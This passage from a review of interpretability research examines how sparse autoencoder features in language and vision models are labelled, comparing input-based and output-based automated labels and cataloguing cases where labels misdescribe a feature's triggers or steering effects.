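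If this is right, we have to specify the level of detail at which a direction counts as a unit. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* proposes two requirements for a unit with a single meaning. It must correspond to one causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. We can't check the second requirement by studying one feature alone, because we have to compare it with smaller parts.

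There is some evidence that features that respond consistently to one kind of thing depend less on chance differences in training. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between this consistency and the stability of features across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder. This is a reason to trust stable features more than unstable ones, but it doesn't show that the network uses them. Autoencoders trained on the same activations could keep finding the same pattern even if later layers don't use it. Méloux and colleagues also cite a study in which autoencoders recovered apparently interpretable parts from networks with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing, so a plausible label can't by itself show that a direction is part of a learned computation.

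Even a large effect can mislead us about what a component normally does. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that depend on the region, so the song stops even though the bird can sing without that region. Hu and colleagues reserve the phrase "causal role" for the operation a component performs, and they would say that an experiment like this establishes only causal relevance.

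The label also needs its own evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, uses the example of sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. A feature may predict a text's sentiment, steering the feature may change the sentiment of the output, and the model may rely on the feature to judge sentiment. Each claim requires a different test. A feature could be active on favourable film reviews and make the output more cheerful when steered, yet have no effect on the model's answer when somebody asks whether a review is favourable.

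A direction could also be a genuine unit of the network without having a good label. In the comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the post's author calls these questions logically independent. A network might work mostly with linear features that people find very hard to understand, or it might represent familiar concepts in a format more complicated than a direction.

### Vehicle and content

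Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. As Williams and colleagues explain, the vehicle is the internal signal whose function is to carry information about something outside the system, and the content is the outside thing or condition it represents. In a note about a meeting, the ink marks are the vehicle and the meeting is the content. Researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in activation space and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment.

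A feature's causal role belongs to the vehicle, which is a direction in the network's activations, while its label describes the content. Ablating the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, changes the network's activations but has no effect on the bridge itself. Even calling the direction a "vehicle" goes beyond the measurements, since it implies that the direction has the function of carrying content. A cautious semirealist would call it a candidate vehicle until there is evidence of that function.

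A feature's content is hard to work out from its causal role, partly because representations can be mistaken. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* follows an account by the philosopher Harding, on which activations represent something only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and the activations could misrepresent it. Suppose a feature is active on both "coffee" and "coffin". Its activity on "coffin" is an error if it represents coffee but not if it represents the letters "coff", and its response profile is the same in both cases.

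To choose between these contents, we need a theory of what gives a representation its content. Williams and colleagues list several candidates, including a representation's relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other representations. Researchers with different theories could therefore disagree about the label even if they agreed about every measurement.

### Freiesleben's two conditions

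In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) bases his two-part test for representation on two things concepts do. A concept applies to some things and not to others, and having it lets us perform certain tasks. For example, a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen.

He calls the condition about responses "coactivation" and the condition about effects "functional role". For instance, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if removing it stops the network from solving common sums it could solve before.

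Freiesleben uses "representation" in the scientific sense, as when the m in Newton's law of gravity represents mass, so a model can meet his conditions without having anything like a mind. He expects most representation to be approximate. He wrote mainly about single units, such as neurons, and concluded that the evidence for human concepts in them was very weak. Ronge and colleagues extended his conditions to sparse autoencoder features.

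The invented "medical advice" feature fails the coactivation condition because it is inactive on advice to see a doctor. Taken literally, the condition can also be too easy to meet. Ronge and colleagues found a feature whose label mentions climate change but which was active on more than 96% of all tokens. It would be active on almost any discussion of climate change, but also on almost any other text. Since a concept applies to some things and not to others, a sensible reading of the condition also requires the feature to be inactive where the concept doesn't apply.

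The condition about functional role also needs care. Ablating the invented feature makes "mg" less likely in a prescription, which changes how the network handles one kind of medical advice, but it has the same effect in a recipe. Freiesleben mentions Boge's suggestion that networks develop proxies, which stand in for a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning. In a network that processed only prescriptions, a feature for quantities with units could serve as a proxy for medical advice.

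Both of Freiesleben's conditions concern responses and effects, which researchers can detect. On his definition, a label is auxiliary only until someone tests it properly, and a label that passes describes detection properties. On a more demanding account of representation, such as Harding's, part of the label could remain auxiliary even after researchers had measured many responses and effects.

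### Where the analogy strains

Physicists study electrons through instruments that respond to them indirectly. A researcher with a copy of a network can read every activation, repeat a run and intervene at any layer. Contact with a direction is therefore easy, but we learn less from it than from contact with an electron, since even the arbitrary horizontal arrow has measurable effects. Chakravartty warns that realism becomes trivial if it requires only belief in some vaguely described cause. Belief in a feature can be trivial even when its causal role is described exactly, because we can give an exact description of the causal role of any direction we choose.

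Easy access doesn't remove all doubt about the causal role either. Researchers can try only a small share of possible texts, and how they measure affects what they find. In activation patching, a common method, they replace an activation with one from a different run. Hu and colleagues note that the result can vary with how researchers alter the input for that run and which measure they use to score the outcome.

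Semirealism was also a response to a long history of abandoned theories, and theories about autoencoder features are too recent to have one. Neuroscience offers a partial substitute. Neuroscientists once proposed that the brain represents faces and other objects with single cells that respond to them. Many later turned to explanations based on patterns across large populations of cells, but they kept the finding that some cells respond to faces, and later experiments confirmed that these cells are involved in perceiving faces. This fits the semirealist's expectation that detected responses outlast the first explanations of them, but it is one case from a different field, so the main reasons for doubting labels have to come from experiments on labels.

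Features also depend on the instrument that finds them. A new autoencoder can produce different features from the same network, whereas a new light meter doesn't change how much light a sheet of glass reflects. Mechanistic Validity concludes that "the instrument creates the object". This is a fair description of how the autoencoder selects directions. It is also partly true of the response profile, because the encoder calculates f and the network never does. But a direction's effect on the network doesn't depend on the autoencoder. If two researchers subtract the same vector from the same activations, the output changes in the same way, however they found the vector.

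The aether was a posit that Fresnel's theory added to explain how light behaves. A label usually begins as a summary of the texts on which a feature is most active. The summary can be inaccurate, but it need not attribute any hidden property to the feature. The label becomes a posit when someone uses it to predict the feature's activity on new texts or to explain the model's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* treats a feature's description as a hypothesis, and *Mechanistic Validity* points out that the texts used to produce a label can't also confirm it. A researcher who uses "medical advice" only as a filing name for a direction makes no claim that a semirealist needs to doubt.

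## Which side of a feature do automated labels describe?

Language models usually label a feature from only a sample of its response profile. The label might also fit the feature's effects, since a feature that is active on recipes may well make recipe words more likely, but this needs testing. Researchers have now tested it for single neurons and for sparse autoencoder features.

### How a program writes and scores a label

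To label a feature automatically, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the network and record how active the feature is on each token. A program then selects the passages with the highest activations, sometimes adding a few weaker ones, and passes them to the explainer, the language model that writes the label. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) call this method MaxAct in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

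Two explainers can describe the same feature differently. The online catalogue Neuronpedia has two labels for one feature of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. GPT-3.5 described the feature as responding to the word "max" or phrases about maximum values, while GPT-4o mini wrote "references to maximum values or limits in a technical context". If the first label is right, the feature should respond to a passage in a novel where a mother sets a maximum bedtime, but if the second is right, it should not.

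To score a label, another language model uses it to predict how active the feature will be on each token of some sample passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Steven Bills and colleagues used this method in 2023, when they had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

Neither step uses the feature's effects. The two versions of the invented "medical advice" feature differ only in their decoder directions, so they are active on the same passages. The explainer would therefore write the same label for both, and the label would get the same score, although only one version affects the score for "mg".

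### GPT-4's labels for neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) put the labels for GPT-2 XL neurons through an early and severe test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked the neurons' responses and effects separately, which the scoring procedure had not done. However, both the network and the explainer are now old, and neurons are harder to describe than autoencoder features.

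To test whether labels describe what neurons respond to, Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 (the top 0.6%) whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They took each label to mean that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases covered by each label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

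On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the strings that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

These labels had scored well because the scoring used few passages. It compared GPT-4's guesses with the neuron's real activations on just ten passages, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will reveal the mistake, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, the correlation between the original score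 and accuracy in the new test was −0.1, but the original scores varied little, all falling between 0.8 and 1, which makes a strong correlation harder to detect.

To test the effects, Huang and colleagues used tasks in which the output depends on the concept in the label. For example, the network should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers ran the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, recorded a neuron's activation, and inserted that value into the run on 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the network should then answer 2001.

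They never found a single neuron that could change an answer in this way, so they swapped groups of neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task, they selected the neurons that GPT-4's labels tied most confidently to the relevant concept. On most tasks, swapping these neurons worked about as well as swapping the same number of random ones, but neurons with labels about numbers did better.

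Another part of the experiment suggests that a neuron's responses can help predict its effects. The researchers also selected neurons by measuring directly how closely their activations followed the concept's words in the test sentences, and swapping those neurons had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. This method had the advantage of using the test sentences themselves. Still, it found neurons that mattered by looking only at responses, so much of the failure must have come from the labels.

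### Writing a label from the outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried giving the explainer information about effects instead. They used two methods, VocabProj and TokenChange.

VocabProj, short for vocabulary projection, multiplies the feature's direction by the vectors that the network uses to score possible next tokens. In the invented network, the vector for "mg" is (1, 0.5). Suppose that "grams" has the vector (0.5, 1) and "doctor" has (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying each by the feature's decoder direction, (0.6, 0.8), gives:

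- "grams": 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1
- "mg": 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0
- "doctor": 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

An explainer given a list with "grams" and "mg" at the top and "doctor" at the bottom might write "units of weight". If we change the decoder direction to (0.5, −1), the results become −0.75 for "grams", 0 for "mg" and 0.75 for "doctor", so this method distinguishes the two versions of the feature. The real method also applies the network's final normalization step and gives the explainer the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.

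VocabProj does not account for how later layers process a feature's contribution. That probably explains why its labels describe outputs less well for features in early layers, which have more layers after them. TokenChange includes the effect of later layers by running the network on 32 random passages with the feature fixed at a high value and recording the average change in every token's score. The explainer then receives the tokens whose scores changed most.

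Both methods take little computation. For the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that MaxAct needs about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and almost 400 times as much as TokenChange.

### One test for inputs and one for outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the methods on about 12,000 features from four models: Gemma 2, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions. They used single neurons from the last model and autoencoder features from the others. Some of the autoencoders worked on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Others worked on the output of each layer's MLP, one of the components that add to that vector.

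In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. Each sentence's score is the feature's highest activation in it. The label passes if the first five sentences have a higher average score than the unrelated five.

This test is easy to pass. Suppose the sentences for "medical advice" are two prescriptions and three recommendations to see a doctor, and the unrelated sentences are about football. The invented feature is 1 on the prescriptions and 0 on everything else, so it averages 0.4 on the medical sentences and 0 on the football sentences. The label passes, even though the feature is inactive on most of the medical advice.

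For the output test, the researchers steer the feature while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They repeat this at four steering strengths, set by how far each one shifts the model's predictions, to produce 12 short texts. They do the same with two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then picks which of the three sets of texts matches the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

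The table shows the percentage of labels that passed each test, with the input test first. "All data" means the explainer saw the activating passages and both lists of tokens, and "all labels" means the researchers combined the three separate labels. The scores come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, some via copies on the benchmark site Wizwand. The margins of error are one to three points.

| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All data | All labels |
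|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1, MLP | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
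| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

MaxAct beats both output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, on the input test in every row, often by a wide margin. The paper reports that the output-based methods beat MaxAct on the output test across all the models, but its scores are less uniform. VocabProj and TokenChange are clearly ahead for Gemma 2's residual stream and for the Llama neurons. For Llama's residual stream, MaxAct ties with TokenChange and beats VocabProj by more than seven points, and for GPT-2 small's residual stream all three methods are about equal. Wizwand also lists output scores for Gemma 2's MLP features, where TokenChange got 40.3%, VocabProj 37.2% and MaxAct 35.1%.

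Combining the information usually helps. Giving the explainer all the data scores higher than MaxAct on the input test in every row, so knowing a feature's effects seems to help the explainer describe what the feature responds to. Joining the three labels gives the best output score in the table for three of the six sets, but a lower input score than MaxAct for five of them. For the Llama neurons, VocabProj alone describes outputs better than any combination.

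Guessing inflates output scores. If the judge recognises some labels and guesses at random on the rest, the 49.2% for MaxAct on Gemma 2's residual stream means the judge recognises about 24% of the labels. The same calculation gives 35% for VocabProj and 50% for the three labels joined together. So even the best labels for these features leave half of the effects unrecognised, in a test where the alternatives are random features.

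Bad labels may not explain all of the failures. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features score low on outputs because each MLP changes the residual stream only gradually, which makes those features harder to steer. If steering a feature hardly changes the text, no label will help the judge. The judge seems adequate, since it did better than three graduate students at the same task in a check on 100 features.

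### A feature for business competition that promotes war

One feature in the study is active mainly on passages about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. A label based only on the passages would mention business, and one based only on the tokens the feature promotes would mention war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence and conclude that the feature promotes the concept of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

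Neither "business competition" nor "war" meets both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept. The feature is active on text about business competition, but manipulating it changes how much the model writes about war. "War" fits the effects, but it fails the condition about responses if the feature is inactive on accounts of battles. A label such as "war as a figure of speech for competition" might meet both conditions, though an explainer is unlikely to produce it from one kind of evidence.

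This feature isn't a rare exception. The researchers compared MaxAct and VocabProj labels for 100 features of Gemma 2. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23 features, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the MaxAct one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. In one of these pairs, the MaxAct label was about notable places, organizations and events, while the VocabProj label was about self-reflection and purpose. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so agreement among all features could well be lower.

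Information about a feature's outputs can also reveal inputs that activate it but that the usual procedure misses. In some of Gemma 2's autoencoders, up to 29% of the features are "dead", meaning never active on the text in the catalogue's sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens and labels that VocabProj and TokenChange had produced for such features. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLPs. In nearly three-quarters of the successes, the prompt was just one of the listed tokens after the marker that opens a text. Sentences written from the labels succeeded in only 12%, so most of the successes came from the token lists rather than the labels.

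### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues had already scored labels by intervention in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Paulo's team found that this score was negatively correlated with several input-based scores. Features whose inputs were easier to describe tended to have effects that were harder to describe.

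We would expect this if some features are output features, which are easier to recognise by what they promote than by what activates them. For example, a feature might be active wherever the next word is likely to be "of". The passages that activate it could be about anything, so an explainer looking for a shared subject would find none or invent one. The list of tokens the feature promotes would immediately show what it does.

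The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents* checked the labels that a program called Delphi had written for 50 features of Gemma 2, and judged that 38% of the labels failed. Some of the failed labels described input patterns when the feature was about predicting output. Others were too broad, too narrow or false.

The paper also describes an AI agent that could steer the model and revise its labels. The agent matched Delphi's scores, and human experts with a full set of tools scored worse than both. The experts may have written worse labels, but if the score depends on predicting activations, a person will also lose points for replacing a description of a feature's inputs with a correct description of its effects.

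The same gap appears when researchers compare whole autoencoders. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and ranked them by how interpretable their features were and by how useful they were for steering. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was about 0.3. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because the study compares autoencoders, it doesn't measure how often individual labels are misleading.

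### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng multiply a feature's encoder direction by the network's vectors for input tokens to find which tokens should activate it. As VocabProj does, they multiply the decoder direction by the vectors for output tokens to find which tokens the feature should promote. Their method needs neither a sample of passages nor an explainer. For one feature of Gemma 2, the promoted tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", so a reader hardly needs a label.

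Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in both spelling and the network's vectors, and if its influence is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features in each layer of two Gemma 2 models meet this standard on the output side. The share depends on the thresholds, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same when Liu and Deng varied them.

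In Llama 3.1, almost no features in the first layers have a coherent list of output tokens, but more than half do in the last layer. Lists of input tokens are coherent for many early features and very few later ones. An early feature is therefore more likely to have a good short label for the words it responds to, and a late feature for the words it promotes. Gemma 2 doesn't show this split because it uses the same vectors for input and output tokens.

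A list computed from weights is only a prediction about the feature's effects, so Liu and Deng tested it by ablation. They removed semantic features and measured the change in the score of the token at the top of each list. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature active at the same place in the text. The semantic feature had the larger effect in at least 88% of pairs in every layer tested. Removing it typically changed the score by 0.8 to 7.1 points, compared with 0.13 or less for the non-semantic feature. They ran this test on the prompt that activated each feature most strongly, so it is good evidence about strong activations but not weak ones.

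Liu and Deng also looked for effects that no list of tokens would show. Attention moves information between positions in a text. Each position has a query, which helps determine which positions it receives information from, and a key, which helps determine which positions receive information from it. They found features that strongly affect queries or keys in the next layer. Removing a feature they identified as important for queries typically changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature. A feature like this might be active on a recognisable kind of text but promote no particular word, because it mainly affects which positions the next layer moves information from.

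### What a label from one side can support

A semirealist can accept a MaxAct label as a summary of detected responses, to the extent that it predicts activations on new texts. Anything the label implies about effects is auxiliary until somebody tests it by intervening on the feature. A TokenChange label summarises detected effects, so its implications about responses are auxiliary. A semirealist should be more cautious about VocabProj labels, because the method calculates effects without observing them.

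The right label therefore depends on the task. To find conversations in which a model gave medical advice, we need a label that describes what the feature responds to, and an estimate of how many such conversations the feature misses. A score from the output test is irrelevant to this task. To stop the model from stating doses, we need to know the feature's effects on the output, so "units of weight" would be a more useful label for the invented feature than "medical advice".

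Explaining why a model produced a particular sentence takes evidence about both what a feature responds to and how it affects the output. The feature has to be active on that text, and removing it has to change the sentence. If a model wrote "bidding war" in a report on a company takeover, the feature for business competition might be part of the explanation. We would need its responses to explain why it was active and its effects to explain why the model wrote "war". But someone who saw only the label "war" and used the feature to search for conversations about armed conflict would mostly find business news.

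## How can a label be wrong when the feature's effects are real?

A feature can activate on a specific range of texts and change the output in a repeatable way even when its label is wrong. Sometimes the label names the wrong trigger, or describes the trigger well but leaves out important effects. Sometimes one label fits several features, only one of which influences the behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

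### Labels that name the wrong trigger

Ronge and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 33,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They set the strength of steering with a coefficient, where zero leaves the model unchanged, positive values strengthen the feature and negative values weaken it.

Ronge and colleagues first looked for a feature that behaves as its label suggests, and found one in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It is active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on coffee words in German and Japanese translations of the same passage, though it misses some specialised terms such as "portafilter". They wrote sixteen sentences in four groups, ranging from subjects like quantum physics to freshly made coffee, and the feature's activation rose from each group to the next. Given the words "My favorite drink is", the model normally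 continued with a margarita, but when they steered the model with this feature at a coefficient of 2, it continued with coffee. At a coefficient of −2, it completed a sentence about a Brazilian crop with "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee".

Here the label and the causal role agree, and the label needs little correction. Even this feature is imperfect, because it appears to be active on part of the word "Coffin" when that word stands alone.

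In a passage about coffee shops and funerals, the layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff" in both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". Llama normally reads "coffee" as one token, without a separate "coff" token, and the feature didn't respond to the coffee terms in a passage about a barista. The label is therefore wrong, since the feature can be active on text unrelated to coffee and inactive on text about it.

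Ronge and colleagues prompted the model with the start of a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The model normally continued with "coffin", but steering the feature with a coefficient of −20 made it write "casket" instead. The text was still about a burial, so steering had changed the word but not the subject. A coefficient of 10 made the model name coffee as its favourite drink, which on its own would have seemed to confirm the label. Both results make sense if the feature promotes words beginning with "coff" and the rest of the text determines which of them fits.

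That rule is still a guess, since each result comes from a single continuation. We can keep the narrower role claim that the feature is active on "coff" and that lowering it replaced "coffin" in one sentence, but not the claim that it responds to coffee. "Words beginning with 'coff'" would be a better label, and an automated labeller can come close to it, since a feature in layer 1 already has the label "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". Ronge and colleagues object that features were supposed to correspond to human concepts, and a string of letters is a poor substitute. This is a good objection to claims about what autoencoders find, but it gives us no reason to doubt the feature's measured role.

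A badly chosen test can make a wrong label look right, as happened with a feature labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts". When Ronge and colleagues increased the feature's activation and asked for a country in North Africa, the model answered "Morocco" instead of "Algeria". But the feature is also active on "morsel" and "morals", and increasing it after the words "My day starts" made the model write repeatedly about the morning. The feature does influence words containing "mor", but it isn't specific to the country. Again, a label about letters would be better, but nobody would have thought of it after testing only questions about Africa.

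Another feature has the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It is active on exposure to loud noise and exposure to new ideas, as expected, but also on a photographer's exposure settings. With a coefficient of −10, the model stopped writing that a photographer can adjust the exposure of an image and referred instead to the way a picture looks. The feature's response to all three senses of the word and its effect on the photography text are real, but the label wrongly restricts it to hazards and experiences. "The word 'exposure'" is clearly a better label.

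The revised label may still be incomplete. Lowering the same feature also removed protective glasses from the model's advice about chemical experiments, although the original advice didn't contain the word "exposure". The feature might promote the idea of protection as well as the word. Or the glasses might have disappeared only because steering disturbed the model, since many small disturbances can change which of several reasonable sentences it writes. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts, the label is wrong or steering failed.

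A label can also be wrong about which part of a phrase matters. One feature is labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it is inactive on the word "coffee" alone and active on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". Raising the feature makes the model write about drinks, first water and then wine, so the label describes its effects fairly well. The label "something that a person drinks, after words such as 'cup of'" would also describe when the feature is active.

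Other labels are too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) presents a system for writing labels and gives two examples where it improved on existing ones. One feature was labeled as being about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all. The new label named the programming language Dart and some of its software components, and texts written to fit this label activated the feature strongly. A second feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", although its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

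"Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the old label was true of the examples. But descriptions of different breadth can fit the same few examples, and the labeller chose one that was much too broad. In both cases the feature does respond to its narrow trigger, and a more specific label corrects the broad one. The new label corrects only the account of what the feature responds to, since neither example tests the feature's effects on the output.

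### A cue in place of a concept

The same mistake can affect claims about much more important concepts. Researchers have looked for features involved in reasoning by picking those that are much more active on texts in which somebody works through a problem than on ordinary texts. But those texts also contain phrases such as "Let's break down", and a feature that responds only to such phrases would pass this test.

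Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text and inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or short phrases into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting small increases. In the 14 combinations that the main results cover, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large increase.

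Features that didn't respond to inserted words were given a harder test. The language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might be responding to, then wrote texts meant to show that the feature wasn't responding to reasoning. Some texts contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature. Others reworded a piece of reasoning and were meant to leave the feature inactive. None of the 248 features in this test passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, and others to formal openings such as "We are given".

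The features are more active on the reasoning texts, and some have strong effects. In a small steering experiment, raising one feature cut a model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Raising two others reduced the score by less. But the claim that the features track reasoning is wrong. "Phrases that introduce an explanation" would be a more accurate label for many of them, so they can't be relied on to observe reasoning.

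Ma and colleagues offer a partial explanation for these results. An autoencoder's sparsity penalty applies to every active feature, so it favours something that one feature can capture over something spread thinly across many. Suppose a fixed cue in a text, such as the word "wait", has a size of 1 along one direction in the activations. The rest of what distinguishes the reasoning also has a total size of 1, but is spread evenly over 100 other directions at right angles to one another, so its size along each is 0.1. In a simplified autoencoder with one feature per direction, the penalty reduces every activation by a fixed amount, say 0.2, and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue's activation is then 0.8, and the other 100 activations are zero. If the rest had been spread over only four directions, its size along each would have been 0.5, leaving four activations of 0.3.

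Real autoencoders are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues present this only as a reason to expect the problem. Their results don't show that the models lack internal representations of reasoning. Such representations could be spread over many features, or mixed with cues in the same feature. Researchers chose the candidate features by comparing texts, so the failure rate applies to that way of choosing features, not to automated labels in general.

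### Triggers in images

Autoencoders for image models raise a further problem, because a feature may be active in a place that doesn't contain what activated it. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, divides a picture into patches and passes information between them. A feature can therefore be highly active on a patch of floor because of something elsewhere in the picture.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced the activity of features in CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, back to the image patches that produced it. One feature, which they call "roaring face", needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. "Open mouth" would therefore be the wrong label, but the feature's response to the whole combination would still be real, and "roaring face" describes it reasonably well.

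Another of their features is labelled "Despair". In one picture, its most active patch was in the background, but tracing showed that spilled pills elsewhere had caused the activity. Han and colleagues report that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. If so, it should be inactive for a picture of someone weeping at a graveside, which makes "Despair" too general a label and "a frowning face with spilled pills" a more accurate one.

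To check their method, they started with a blank image and added patches of the original in order of importance. The patches identified by tracing restored a feature's activity better than the patches where the feature was most active. They also examined the first 100 features in each layer by hand, looking for ones whose activity was in a different place from its cause. These were rare in the early layers but made up about 14% of the features examined in layer 22. This judgement was partly subjective, and both tests cover only what activates a feature, not its effects on later computation.

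Putting a feature into words may lose information. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a test in which a language model predicted which image would activate a feature more. Its predictions were better when it was given the most activating images than when it was given a description it had written from them. Adding images that barely activated the feature improved the predictions substantially. A labeller given such contrasts is more likely to detect that the mouth alone isn't enough, but the label may still omit some of what the images show.

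### Labels that leave out effects

In its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias and politics. One, labeled "Gender bias awareness", was active on discussions of gender bias. As its steering factor rose from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score increased by 10% and its age bias score by 13% on BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. From the label, we might have expected raising the feature to reduce gender bias and have little effect on other kinds of bias.

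The study's appendix, Durmus et al. (2024), *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, includes an example that makes the first result less surprising. Without steering, the model completed a sentence about a nurse with both "he" and "she". At a steering factor of 5, it used only "she", with the explanation that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. The steered answer was, in a sense, more focused on gender bias, but it also relied on the stereotype. Anthropic suggests that too much emphasis on gender could have raised the score, and adds that an automated label can give a feature's topic without showing which direction the feature pushes.

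The feature does respond to discussions of gender bias, and both measured effects are real, but the label wrongly implies that the feature reduces bias. We could write a longer label, such as "discussions of gender bias; raises gender and age bias scores", but this would only record the effects that Anthropic happened to test. It wouldn't help us predict unmeasured effects, just as the words "gender bias" didn't help us predict the effect on age bias.

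Raising another feature, labeled as opposition to abortion, increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as the label suggests, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. Raising a feature related to immigration increased those answers by only 3.9%. The immigration feature's full description is about immigrants or foreigners taking jobs from native workers. This narrower subject makes its small effect less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the abortion feature had such a large effect on anti-immigration answers.

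When Durmus et al. used an ordinary prompt to instruct the model to be generally in favour of abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time, compared with 51% when they instructed it to be generally against abortion. The pattern isn't uniform, since instructing it to strongly support abortion rights gave 41%. But it suggests that the model associates opposing abortion with opposing immigration even without feature steering. If so, "anti-abortion" may be a good label for the direction, and the effect on immigration answers may come from how the rest of the network uses that direction. A better label could mention immigration, but to predict the effect in advance we would need to know about the network's other associations.

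Some labels matched their features' effects much better. Raising the feature for neutrality and impartiality reduced bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, with some loss of accuracy. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives also reduced bias and left accuracy about the same. The role claim and the label claim both broadly hold for these two features, although a careful label for the neutrality feature would include the loss of accuracy.

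In Ronge and colleagues' appendix, a feature in layer 18 has the label "references to coffee and its cultural significance". When they steered with it at coefficients of 20 and 30, the model produced fragments about tea estates and grades of tea leaf. Text usually becomes incoherent at such strengths, but the incoherent text from four other coffee features in the same layer was mostly words about coffee, cafés or wine. This difference is some evidence that the feature promotes tea-trade vocabulary. The label omits this effect, and one that mentioned both drinks might be better. At a coefficient of 5, however, the model named coffee as its favourite drink, so the right description also depends on steering strength.

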